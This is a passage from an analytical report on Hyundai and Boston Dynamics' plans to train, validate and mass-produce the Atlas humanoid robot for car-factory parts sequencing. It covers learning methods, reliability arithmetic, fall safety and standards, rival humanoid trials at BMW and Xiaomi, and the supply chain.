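Atlas also learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, through a method called reinforcement learning. A model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. For lifting, the reward might rise when the load leaves the ground and fall when the robot stumbles. This method doesn't require people to demonstrate every movement, but they do have to write a reward that describes the job well and build a simulation that resembles the real world.

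A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and many copies can practise at once. For a demonstration described in CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, engineers recorded a person in a motion-capture suit and had more than 4,000 digital Atlases practise the movements for six hours. They varied the conditions with slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints so that the learned movements would still work on a real robot that differed slightly from the simulated one.

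Harder movements can take far more practice. In May 2026, Boston Dynamics showed Atlas using its knees and both arms to lift and carry a small 23-kilogram refrigerator. The robot had practised for millions of hours in parallel simulation, according to *Boston Dynamics Trained Humanoid Robot for Millions of Hours to Move a Mini-Fridge* (Gonzales, 2026). One robot working without a break would need about 114 years to practise for a million hours. With many simulations running at once, the project took only weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Humanoid Robot Video*.

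The two methods suit different parts of a factory job. Reinforcement learning works well for balance and heavy lifting because a simulator can model rigid bodies and gravity fairly accurately. It is harder to simulate how a rubber seal bends or how a clip feels when it catches, so demonstrations on the real part are more useful for those tasks. Boston Dynamics began working with the Toyota Research Institute in October 2024, mainly on learning from demonstrations. In February 2025, it announced a partnership on reinforcement learning with the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory led by Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert.

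### Google DeepMind, Boston Dynamics and Nvidia

In its May 2026 presentation to investors, Hyundai Motor Group described two AI "brains" for Atlas. Google DeepMind provides a reasoning layer, and Boston Dynamics provides what Hyundai calls the physical AI layer.

In sequencing, the reasoning layer might interpret an instruction, notice that a container is empty and decide to fetch the part from another one. The physical layer would then control the robot's body so that it picks up the part without falling over. The slides don't define the boundary between the layers, and some decisions, such as whether to retry a failed grasp, could belong to either.

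The division lets a large reasoning model run more slowly than the system that controls balance. A robot that starts to tip has to move its foot within a fraction of a second, but it can usually wait a second or two for a decision about which container to visit next. The factory's software already supplies the list of parts for ordinary sequencing, so Atlas may need DeepMind's layer mainly when something unexpected happens.

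DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models build on Gemini, its general AI model. Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* (2026) presents the partnership as a way to take Atlas beyond manufacturing to a wider range of complex work. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, told The Robot Report that real-world data is expensive to collect. In the nearer term, she said, DeepMind is looking for ways for the Atlas robots it receives to learn without seeing every object in advance. This could greatly reduce the teaching Atlas needs in a car factory with thousands of parts.

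Aaron Saunders, who spent nearly two decades at Boston Dynamics and was its chief technology officer, left in November 2025 to lead robotics hardware engineering at DeepMind.

Nvidia, the American chip company, supplies computing hardware and simulation software. Boston Dynamics said in March 2025 that it was building Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for humanoid robots, into Atlas. Jetson Thor lets a robot run large AI models on board, so it does not need a distant data centre for every movement. Boston Dynamics also said it was using Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for training robots in simulation, to develop skills in walking and handling objects. Isaac Lab can run thousands of simulated robots at once on Nvidia's chips, which makes the kind of practice described above feasible.

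Nvidia and the Group announced a broader robotics plan after talks in Seoul in June 2026. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the companies were "very very close" to industrialising robotics. Nvidia sells the chips that such robots use, so his optimism is not strong evidence that Atlas is nearly ready.

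### What the published research found

The most relevant research on Atlas itself concerns large behavior models, each of which learns many physical tasks from demonstrations, much as a language model learns from many kinds of text. In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics showed one controlling the research version of Atlas through a long series of tasks that combined walking with handling objects.

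Boston Dynamics described the model in a post called *Large Behavior Models and Atlas Find New Footing*. The model has 450 million parameters, the adjustable numbers represented by $\theta$ in the formula above. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. Each time it runs, it predicts 48 actions, enough for 1.6 seconds of movement. The robot normally carries out the first 24, then the model predicts again from new camera images. Planning a short stretch at a time makes the movement smoother, and frequent updates let Atlas react if something moves.

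In the main demonstration, Atlas cleared a cart of Spot parts. It folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a bin for the face plates, and then emptied another bin behind it. This task is closer to parts sequencing than the acrobatics in Atlas's older videos, though the robot didn't have to follow a production list or keep up with an assembly line.

Early versions of the model could not recover when a part fell or a bin lid closed. The researchers demonstrated how to recover and retrained the model, and Atlas could then do so without any change to the underlying method. Atlas could also perform some tasks 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the operator had demonstrated them, with little effect on the results, so an operator's slow, careful movements need not limit the robot's speed. The post is evidence that the method can work, but it has no table of success rates and gives little indication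 of how often the method succeeds.

The Toyota Research Institute tested the general approach more thoroughly on a different type of robot. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes models trained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data. The researchers compared them with models each trained on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which model they were testing. When trained further on a new task, the broadly trained models matched the single-task models with about a third to a fifth as much data from that task.

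This is strong evidence that experience with one task can help with another. But the robots were pairs of arms fixed at a table, which do not have to walk, balance or lift a 20-kilogram part, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for Atlas.

Google DeepMind's first technical report on the subject, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes experiments done mostly with a two-armed robot on a table. With at most 100 demonstrations of each new short task, the model succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of eight tasks. Recording those demonstrations took between 15 minutes and an hour. The researchers collected between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each long, intricate task, such as packing a lunch box, and the model's average success rate on these tasks was 79 percent.

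Later in 2025, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, which uses one model to break a request into steps and check progress, and another to turn each step into movements. DeepMind also reported that some skills learned on one robot worked on others with different bodies, including Apptronik's humanoid. If this holds for Atlas, Boston Dynamics could benefit from data that other robots collect. But Boston Dynamics supplies its own physical layer, so DeepMind's results for movement may not apply directly to Atlas.

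DeepMind's 2026 follow-up, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, improved the planning model and added the ability to read gauges and other instruments. DeepMind developed this ability with Boston Dynamics for Spot's inspection rounds. Their joint work is practical evidence that the two companies can combine their systems, although reading a gauge does not require a robot to handle anything.

### Whether people can teach Atlas most tasks in a day

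Hyundai Motor Group claims that people can teach Atlas most tasks in under a day. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a task and what counts as having learned it.

A narrow reading is plausible. Suppose the task is to move one type of strut from one type of container to a dolly, and Atlas already knows how to walk, grasp and carry. If each demonstration takes 30 seconds, including the time to put the part back, an operator could record 100 in 50 minutes. Engineers could then train the model for several hours and test it the same day. DeepMind's results suggest this much training may be enough for the robot to succeed most of the time.

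A factory manager would probably expect more than that. The table estimates the robot time needed under different meanings of "taught". The estimates allow 30 seconds per demonstration or trial of a short task and two minutes for a long one, and exclude model training time.

| What "taught" means | Work required | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas usually succeeds with one part | 100 demonstrations | 50 minutes |
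| Atlas usually completes a long, intricate task | 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations | 67 to 167 hours |
| Atlas usually succeeds with 1,000 parts, each taught separately | 100,000 demonstrations | 833 hours |
| Testers can be fairly sure that Atlas fails less than once in 1,000 attempts | About 3,000 trials without a failure | 25 hours |

The last row uses a standard statistical rule. If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Even if Atlas learned a task perfectly in an hour, one robot would need more than a day to show that it met this standard. Ten robots could do the same number of trials in two and a half hours, so whether the work fits into "a day" also depends on how many robots the centre uses.

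The thousand parts in the third row are a greater difficulty. Many boxes differ only in size, and many brackets only in the position of a hole. If Atlas could learn to handle new parts from their resemblance to familiar ones, a day's teaching could cover a whole family of parts, and the claim would be much more impressive. DeepMind is working on this problem, but the Group has not shown that Atlas can learn this way across a factory's range of parts.

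The refrigerator took weeks rather than a day, but Boston Dynamics was developing a new way to lift with the whole body, and the next large object should be quicker with that method. The example does not disprove a claim about "most" tasks, but it suggests that the claim leaves out the work of developing the basic skills that each new task relies on.

For the Group's claim to matter at the Metaplant, a factory team should be able to introduce an unfamiliar part one morning and have Atlas handle it at normal speed the next day, without help from Boston Dynamics' researchers. The Group could demonstrate this with a list of parts chosen by someone outside the company, but it has not published such a test. The claim is believable for simple additions to the tasks Atlas can already do, but there is no good evidence yet that it holds for most jobs in a car factory.

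Even a slower process could be worthwhile, because once one Atlas has learned a task, Boston Dynamics can copy the software to others. A week of teaching may therefore serve hundreds of robots. Copying helps most when workstations are alike, and robots at a plant with different racks or lighting may need some extra training.

### Whether factory data will keep improving Atlas

The Group also expects Atlas to improve continuously as robots working in its factories send data back to the training centre. The investor presentation calls this a "flywheel" and mentions "millions of hours" of data.

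The full cycle can't begin until Atlas works in a factory. Until 2028, the centre will depend mostly on its own robots. A robot working two eight-hour shifts a day for 250 days would record 4,000 hours a year, so 250 robots would be needed to collect a million hours in a year. The planned fleet of 25,000 could collect 100 million hours a year on the same schedule. But if the Group counts simulated practice, it has already passed a million hours with the refrigerator alone. Simulated hours are useful, but they can't reveal problems that nobody included in the simulation.

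*공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI* (설, 2026) reports that the Group is already using data from its Singapore factory to help Atlas learn about its working environment, including how to identify parts and plan its movements. Factory records can show where parts are and how often they move, and can help engineers build a more realistic simulation. But they do not usually include how hard a worker gripped a part or how the worker turned it to fit a slot. For that, the centre needs recordings from a robot or from a person wearing sensors.

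Boston Dynamics also collects data from its other robots at hundreds of customer sites. Spot's recordings may help Atlas find its way around a factory and recognise equipment, and Stretch's may help with boxes. Neither robot has hands like Atlas's, so their data is probably less useful for picking up a door handle or a bundle of wires.

Published research gives some support to the idea of a cycle. Atlas learned to recover from dropped parts after researchers added examples and retrained it, and the Toyota Research Institute found that broad experience reduced the data needed for new tasks. But neither result shows steady improvement over many rounds in a factory. Retraining can also make a robot worse at something it used to do well, so engineers have to repeat old tests each time as well as run new ones.

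No published record shows successive versions of Atlas performing the same tasks at the training centre. Such a record would be the best early evidence for the Group's claim. Ideally, it would show the success rate, the number of times a person had to help, and the hours of demonstrations each new part required. If those hours fell from ten to one as the centre's data grew, the cycle would clearly be making Atlas easier to teach. A rising total of recorded hours would show only that the centre was collecting more data.

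Atlas may also become harder to improve as it gets better. If it failed once in 100 picks, a million picks would give engineers 10,000 failures to learn from. At one failure in 10,000, they would have only 100, and many of those might have different causes. A large fleet would help because it would encounter rare problems more often. This makes the Group's plan difficult, because Atlas has to become reliable enough for factories to use in large numbers before those factories can supply most of the data meant to make it more reliable.

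## What Atlas must prove before it joins the production line

Hyundai Motor Group has made the 2028 start conditional on "process-by-process validation", which means Atlas must pass separately at each defined piece of factory work, such as sequencing roof rails for one assembly line. If it passes at roof rails, it still has to pass at suspension struts. In its May 2026 investor presentation, the group divided "real-world validation" into use-case verification, operational data and applicability, but gave no numbers for any of them.

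In the Association for Advancing Automation's podcast interview *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026), Durbin, Boston Dynamics' director of product for Atlas, said the robot should do a job reliably, keep up with the required volume and pass site acceptance testing. In such a test, the buyer checks at its own plant that a machine does what the seller promised. Atlas would also have to handle exceptions, such as an empty container or a part without a barcode.

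BMW Group has published a fuller outline of how it tests humanoids. It first assesses a robot on paper, then tries it in the robot maker's laboratory on real tasks from BMW factories. If that works, BMW runs a short test in one of its plants, followed by a pilot. The training centre in Georgia corresponds roughly to BMW's laboratory stage. Boston Dynamics was still teaching Atlas car-factory tasks and verifying them there in mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

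### What the tests would have to measure

A useful test of sequencing would cover at least the five measures in this table.

| Measure | What to count | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Parts that reach the right slot | Testers may include attempts that a person rescued |
| Cycle time | Seconds per part, including walking and retries | An average can hide a few long delays |
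| Time between interventions | Working hours before a person has to help | A robot that spends much of its time waiting needs less help |
| Damage | Scratched, bent or cracked parts | Some damage appears only after installation |
| Safety | Falls, collisions and failures to stop for a person | A short trial may have no accidents even if the robot is dangerous |

The Group has not published a target or a result for Atlas on any of these measures. When it does, the figures should all come from the same run, because a robot can improve one measure at the expense of another. It could drop fewer parts by moving slowly, or avoid choosing wrong parts by calling a person whenever it was unsure.

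Boston Dynamics publishes reliability figures for Spot, but they don't show how reliable Atlas will be. The investor presentation lists 3,000 hours between human interventions for Spot. The Korea Daily reports a mission success rate of 99 percent for two Spots at a Singapore factory owned by the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, where they have made more than 90,000 inspections since April. On those rounds, Spot walks and takes readings, and it can usually retake a blurred picture. Atlas has to handle parts, and if it made 60 picks an hour, it would need to make 180,000 in a row without help to match Spot's 3,000 hours.

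### How small error rates add up

If an assembly line builds 60 cars an hour and Atlas picks one part for each, it makes 480 picks in an eight-hour shift. At a 99 percent success rate, about five picks fail each shift. At 99.9 percent, about one fails every two shifts.

The number grows with the parts per car. If $N$ is the number of cars, $k$ the number of parts Atlas picks for each car and $p$ the chance that a pick succeeds, the expected number of failures is

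$$F = Nk(1-p)$$

The table gives the expected failures in a shift of 480 cars.

| Parts per car | Picks per shift | Failures at 99% | Failures at 99.9% | Failures at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 9,600 | 96 | 9.6 | 0.96 |

If failures are independent, the chance that all $k$ parts for a car are picked correctly is $p^k$, where $p$ is the success rate per pick. With 20 parts and a 99 percent success rate, that is about 82 percent, so nearly one car in five would have at least one failed pick. At 60 cars an hour, the line would need a pick every three seconds, which is too fast for one robot. At 30 seconds a pick, the job would take ten robots, but their failures would all affect the same line.

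How much a failure matters depends on whether Atlas detects it. If the robot drops a part and picks it up again, the factory loses a few seconds, but if it puts the wrong part in a slot without detecting the error, the mistake may reach a car. Suppose Atlas succeeds at 99 percent of picks and corrects nine out of ten failures itself. With one part per car, people would then have to fix one failure every two shifts instead of about five a shift, the same as if its picking had improved to 99.9 percent. In Boston Dynamics' laboratory demonstration with engine covers, Atlas detected and reacted to covers that did not go in, as well as to trips and collisions, but the company did not say how often this worked.

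Failures that Atlas can't correct take up workers' time. If a person needs five minutes to reach the robot, fix the problem and restart it, five failures take about 25 minutes of a shift. Ninety-six would take eight hours, a worker's entire shift, so reliability has a large effect on what the robot costs to run.

High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. At 60 picks an hour, one robot would take 50 hours, or just over six shifts, to complete the 3,000 faultless trials needed to show a success rate above 99.9 percent. Showing 99.99 percent would take about 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of single shifts. A change to the software or the hands could require repeating some of the tests. Validating hundreds of processes one at a time could take years unless the Group can show that success with one part is good evidence for similar ones.

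### Why switching Atlas off can be dangerous

The emergency stop on a conventional robot arm cuts power to its motors, and brakes hold its joints. The arm is bolted to the floor, so it stays where it is. Atlas stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its joints. If the power is cut while it is standing, the robot can fall, and it weighs 90 kilograms, not counting anything it is carrying. Brakes on its joints would not solve the problem, because the robot can topple even with its joints locked.

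A rigid pole gives a rough estimate of how fast Atlas could hit the floor if it fell. When a pole of length $L$ tips over from standing, its top hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole as tall as Atlas, 1.9 metres, that is about 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres an hour. Atlas would probably fold at the joints and fall differently, but it could still badly hurt a person standing within about two metres.

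It is often safer to give the robot a few seconds to put down its load and crouch before cutting the power. But the robot needs working sensors, motors and software to do this, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. Crouching could also make things worse if someone's arm is caught between the robot and a rack. The designers therefore need different responses for different emergencies, and evidence that the robot will use the right one even when part of it has failed.

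Atlas sometimes falls. The research model fell while trying to walk like a duck in front of a television crew, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics said his team loves such falls because it often learns from them. A duck walk is much harder than walking between racks, so the incident is poor evidence of how often Atlas would fall at work. A better measure would be how many hours it can walk and carry parts between falls, which Boston Dynamics has not published.

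### Safety standards and American workplace rules

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on its integration into a workplace. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact, according to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website about the legal risks of humanoids. Those limits are useful when a robot's arm presses against someone, but they do little to protect people from a whole robot falling on them.

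The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore preparing a separate standard. According to the original proposal, which the British manufacturing association MTA circulated, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks such as AGVs, leaves out robots that balance actively.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots with legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its committee on a more advanced draft. The remaining steps include an international vote that normally lasts 12 weeks, so ISO is very unlikely to publish the final version before 2027. The website Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027, but it is a weak source, and any delay could bring publication close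 to Atlas's planned start.

Even then, the standard will cover only the robot. ISO plans a second part on integration, which matters at the Metaplant because the risk from a fall depends on how wide the aisles are and how many people use them. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not apply to Atlas when someone was steering it remotely.

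ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so the Group can use Atlas before this one is finished. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, enforces workplace safety at private companies in Georgia but has no regulation specifically for robots. Under the "general duty clause" of a 1970 law, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA also has general rules on guarding machines and isolating their energy during repairs. For Atlas, isolating the energy would presumably mean removing the battery and securing the robot against toppling before anyone worked on it.

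OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised. A finished ISO 25785-1 would give the Group clearer requirements and give inspectors something to compare its precautions with. Until the standard is finished, the Group has to rely more on its own assessment of the risk of Atlas falling.

### How Boston Dynamics plans to protect people

Boston Dynamics plans to operate Atlas without a fence, relying on the robot to detect people and pause for them. But a paused robot is still balancing, so it could fall. The distance at which it pauses therefore has to allow for a fall as well as the movement of its arms.

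Machine-safety standards usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If Atlas took one second to detect someone and stop, that person would have come 1.6 metres closer. Adding 1.9 metres in case the robot fell towards them gives a minimum distance of 3.5 metres, and more if Atlas was walking too. Boston Dynamics has not published the robot's stopping time or the distance it uses. At 3.5 metres, Atlas would have to stop for almost everyone who walked along its aisle, which would keep them safe but slow its work. The Group could avoid many of these stops by starting in a part of the sequencing area where few people walk.

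People also have to get used to the robots. New workers at the Metaplant were startled when Spot walked up beside them, so their training now includes time with it. "You can't have people screaming on the factory floor," the head of the training programme told Van Brimmer. Atlas is much bigger than Spot, and a worker who jumps back from it could step in front of an AGV. Workers will need to know how the robot behaves when it pauses, restarts or fails, and how far away to stand.

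### Atlas's trial at the Metaplant

The only well-documented factory trial of Atlas is the roof-rack test of October 2025, before the training centre opened. CBS News' *Will AI-powered humanoid robots someday work alongside us?*, broadcast on *60 Minutes* on 4 January 2026, showed footage of the test. Workers watched the research model practise, and Jackowski said it was the first time Atlas had left the laboratory to do real work.

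Accounts differ slightly on how independently Atlas worked in the trial. The Robot Report says it worked without human help, while *Atlas sorts car parts*, a German technology report from heise online, says it worked in the plant's parts warehouse "largely without human assistance". This could matter because a robot that needs help once an hour is much less useful than one that needs it once a week. Boston Dynamics did not publish the trial's length, the number of racks, the time per rack or the number of failures.

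In the trial, Atlas did its intended first job at the plant where it is due to start, which is good evidence that the robot could do the basic task outside the laboratory. But the trial involved one kind of part and an older model, so it does not show how reliably the product version could sort many kinds of parts over a full shift. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, said in CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* that the robots had to be reliable and affordable, and that this would take time.

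Durbin was more confident in June 2026. She said Atlas was already doing this type of work and that her team was improving its performance, reliability and handling of exceptions. She also said Boston Dynamics could start pilots immediately but preferred to wait until the robot could do more demanding work. Without test results, outsiders can't tell how much improvement is still needed.

Atlas will also begin its first tests outside the car industry in early 2027, at GlobalFoundries' main sites. The companies will first identify suitable tasks and the conditions the robot would have to meet. These tests may provide evidence about working near people, but less about sequencing car parts.

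### What other carmakers' trials have found

The best-documented trial of a humanoid in a car factory was at BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2025. Figure AI's robot Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. BMW reports that in ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts, ran for about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars. Figure AI gives similar totals but counts 11 months. As the customer, BMW had less reason than Figure AI to exaggerate, but it also wanted the project to look successful.

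Figure AI's earlier statements show the risk of relying on a robot maker's claims alone. Chief executive Brett Adcock wrote in February 2025 that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025) found a much smaller project in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*. A BMW spokesman told him that only one robot worked at a time, and that until March it had practised outside production hours. It then moved to live production, still as a single robot doing the same job.

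Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* sets out the requirements for that job. The robot had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and place each part within 5 millimetres. The company wanted it to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift, with no human interventions. These are targets, and Figure AI did not publish the rates the robot achieved.

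The totals give a rough idea of the robot's pace. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84 seconds. The robot may have worked at the required speed and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so the average doesn't prove that it was too slow. But it moved only a little over half as many parts as it could have at 84 seconds per cycle. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours are also only 125 shifts, or about six months of weekday work, rather than ten or 11 months.

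The trial is useful for Atlas mainly as evidence that a humanoid can work regularly in a car factory for months. BMW also found that movements learned in the laboratory transferred to the plant faster than it had expected. The reliability of Figure 02's hardware is a weaker guide to Atlas, which has a different design. Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part, because its designers had to fit complex joints and electronics into a small, hot space. Atlas may have other weak points that only long periods of work will reveal. The trial task was also simpler than sequencing, because the robot handled the same three parts each time and didn't have to follow a changing list of versions.

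The Chinese company Xiaomi has published success rates from its car factory. Its robot took nuts from a feeder and placed them in a fixture, which then tightened them automatically. The nuts' internal grooves and the pull of a magnetic pin made them hard to line up. In a trial described by Robotics and Automation News (2026), the robot worked autonomously for three hours, succeeded 90.2 percent of the time and met the line's 76-second cycle. The test was short, allowing only about 142 cycles at that pace.

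By July 2026, after four months of work, Xiaomi's success rate had risen to 98 percent, one percentage point below the human rate, according to TechNode (2026). But Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not give the cycle time, the number of parts or the degree of autonomy for the newer result. The robot may have become more accurate by working more slowly or getting more help.

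Xiaomi's figures suggest that engineers can quickly reduce a humanoid's errors on one narrow task. They also include a human comparison, which the Group should add to its tests of Atlas, since workers make mistakes too. But at a 98 percent success rate, a robot making 480 picks a shift would fail nearly ten times. Xiaomi's robot also sorted flexible side panels for centre consoles, a job closer to sequencing, and succeeded 90 percent of the time, which would mean 48 failures over the same 480 picks.

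BMW's Spartanburg plant offers a closer comparison with Atlas. BMW announced on 25 June 2026 that Figure AI's next robot, Figure 03, would begin sequencing parts there, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes almost the same job as the one planned for Atlas, with an automated vehicle taking the finished trolley to the assembly line. According to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, the robot also pulls a heavy cart and handles thin-walled parts with both hands.

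Figure AI calls this a first demonstration and has not published success rates or speeds. If BMW releases that data before 2028, it will be the most useful outside evidence on whether a humanoid can do Atlas's first job. Good results would make the Group's plan more believable, though Atlas would still have to pass its own tests. Poor results would be less conclusive, because they might come from problems with Figure 03's hands or software that Atlas does not share.

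## Building 30,000 robots a year and finding work for them

Boston Dynamics is still training Atlas for its first job, but Hyundai Motor Group is already preparing to mass-produce the robot. The Group presented its plans at an investor event that JPMorgan Chase hosted in Boston on 18 May 2026. Six Group companies took part, including Hyundai Motor Company, Kia, Hyundai Mobis and Boston Dynamics. They announced a robot factory and an actuator factory in the United States, both due to open in 2028, and said that Hyundai and Kia plants would take more than 25,000 Atlas robots.

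### Capacity, orders and the first robots in Georgia

News reports often confuse the number of robots the Group could build in a year with the number its car plants will eventually use, or with the number that will start at the Metaplant.

| | Number | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production capacity | 30,000 a year | All the robots the new American factory could make, not only Atlas | 2028 |
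| Orders from within the Group | More than 25,000 in total | Atlas robots for Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide | "Over the next few years" |
| First robots at the Metaplant | Undisclosed | Atlas robots for parts sequencing | 2028 |

The 25,000 Atlas robots are for plants around the world, and Hyundai Motor Group's slides from May give no date for them. Hoodline's *Robot army headed for Hyundai* (2026) had a headline about 25,000 Atlas workers launching at the Georgia plant, and other reports have all 25,000 at work by 2028. The Group has announced neither. About 1,700 people worked at the Metaplant in May, so 25,000 robots there would outnumber the staff by nearly 15 to one.

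The share of the factory's capacity needed for the 25,000 robots ordered depends on how quickly Hyundai and Kia take them, because the Group's target of 30,000 robots is a yearly figure. If the two companies took 5,000 a year for five years, they would use only 17 percent of the capacity. If they took the robots as fast as the factory could build them, it would fill all the orders in ten months. The Investor, a South Korean business news site, calculated a share of about 83 percent, which would be correct only if all 25,000 were delivered within one year.

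New factories seldom reach full capacity at once, as the Metaplant's first full year suggests. The Group's executive chairman, Euisun Chung, seems to expect Atlas production to increase gradually too. In April 2026, he said it would reach 30,000 robots a year in 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026). His date is compatible with the Group's if the factory opens in 2028 and takes about two years to reach full output.

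If Atlas starts work at the Metaplant in January 2028, as Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reported, Boston Dynamics will probably have to build the first robots at its Boston headquarters rather than at the new factory. That suggests a first group of dozens, or perhaps hundreds.

### The American robot factory

In its slides, the Group calls the project "Robotics in America" and describes a factory for "diverse robots" with an initial capacity of 30,000 a year. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive also reported in August that the 30,000 would include humanoids and other robots. Axios reported in January that all 30,000 would be Atlas robots, but the Group's later description doesn't support that.

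The other robots could include Boston Dynamics' Spot and Stretch, and possibly machines from other companies. In January, Hyundai Motor Group said it would build a "robot manufacturing and foundry plant". In the chip industry, a foundry makes chips that other companies designed. The Group may intend something similar for robots. That would help it use the factory's capacity if demand for Atlas grew slowly.

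Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group and Tesla Face Off Again* puts the investment in the robot plant at $5 billion. The Group has not announced a site. Axios placed the factory at the Metaplant, and in May industry officials called the Metaplant the leading candidate, according to an Asia Today report in the Miami Herald. By late July, however, the Group was inspecting sites in several southeastern states, including Georgia, and was expected to choose one by the end of the year, according to 이데일리's *현대차그룹, 美 아틀라스 생산공장 부지 실사 진행…연내 확정 예상* (2026). A new company, Robotics America, will run the factory.

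José Muñoz, Hyundai Motor Company's chief executive, told investors on 26 August that the choice wasn't final. At the end of October, the factory was still just one item in the Group's $26 billion American investment plan, which runs to 2028 (최, 2026, *현대차, 美 앨라배마공장에 6000억 투자…하이브리드·EREV 현지 생산*). By early December, the Group had announced no site, permits or start of construction.

If the Group chooses a site at the end of 2026, it will have one to two years to open the factory on time. The Metaplant produced its first car about two years after its groundbreaking in October 2022. A robot factory should be quicker to build because it doesn't need a paint shop or giant presses, and the Group could save more time by using an existing building. A 2028 opening is possible, but choosing the site a few months late would make it much harder.

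The pace of assembly should be manageable. To make 30,000 robots a year with two eight-hour shifts on 250 days, the factory would need to finish one every eight minutes. Kia's West Point plant finishes a car about every minute. The Group's factory managers already know how to run production lines much faster than the robot factory would need, although robots are an unfamiliar product for them.

The Group also plans to make robots in South Korea. Its slides describe the United States as a centre for developing and validating robots, and South Korea as a centre for designing them for particular uses and bringing them to market quickly. Asia Business Daily reports that the Group will invest about 9 trillion won in Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on South Korea's west coast. Besides a cluster of factories for robots and their parts, the project includes a data centre, a solar power station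 and hydrogen facilities, so the total is a poor guide to how many robots the Group could build there.

### The supply chain

The Group has planned its supply of actuators in more detail than any other part of the supply chain. *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다* (함, 2026) reports that actuators make up an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Hyundai Mobis will run the American actuator factory, which will be able to make more than 350,000 a year. By making actuators itself, the Group hopes to control their cost and quality and reduce the risk of shortages.

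The actuator factory will have to work much faster than the robot factory. On the same two shifts, it would need to finish an actuator every 41 seconds. The actuators also need to be consistent, because a joint that is slightly stiffer or slower than expected could affect how well Atlas balances and places parts.

Mobis announced its partnership with Boston Dynamics in January, but it planned to start making prototypes only in November, at its research centre in Uiwang, near Seoul. It has a confirmed order and expects to start supplying actuators in 2028. Until then, the two companies will test the actuators' performance and reliability. Mobis also plans to roughly double its robotics staff and develop hands, sensing modules and controllers, which it hopes to sell to other humanoid makers.

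This timetable could complicate Atlas's training. The robots at the training centre were working months before Mobis began making prototypes, so they presumably use actuators from another source. Boston Dynamics will need to check that skills learned on those robots also work on robots with Mobis actuators. If the new actuators behave differently, it may have to adjust its software and repeat some validation tests. Putting prototypes into some of the training robots in 2027 would help it find such problems before mass production.

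The Group is building a supply chain with South Korean parts makers for the other components. 권 reports that Atlas needs cameras, AI computers, batteries and hands as well as actuators, and that the Group plans to have the robot's main components ready for mass production in 2027. Some suppliers may need to open American factories. Hyundai has committed to making in the United States more than 80 percent of the cars it sells there by 2030, and Muñoz told investors that the same applied to robotics.

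The Group reorganised in 2026 to manage this work. In May, it created an office to organise joint purchases of robot parts and help reduce costs, 최 reports. Hyundai Glovis will transport parts and robots, while Hyundai AutoEver, the Group's software company, will connect the robots to factory systems. In October, the Group added a robotics strategy team, which industry observers expect to coordinate the companies' development and investment schedules.

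That coordination will matter because the Group plans to open both factories in 2028, the same year Atlas is due to start work at the Metaplant. If the actuators are late, the robot factory will have little to assemble unless Boston Dynamics can get enough from other suppliers. The Group might still meet its date at the Metaplant by using robots from Boston, so an on-time start there would not show that mass production was also on schedule.

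### How many actuators each Atlas needs

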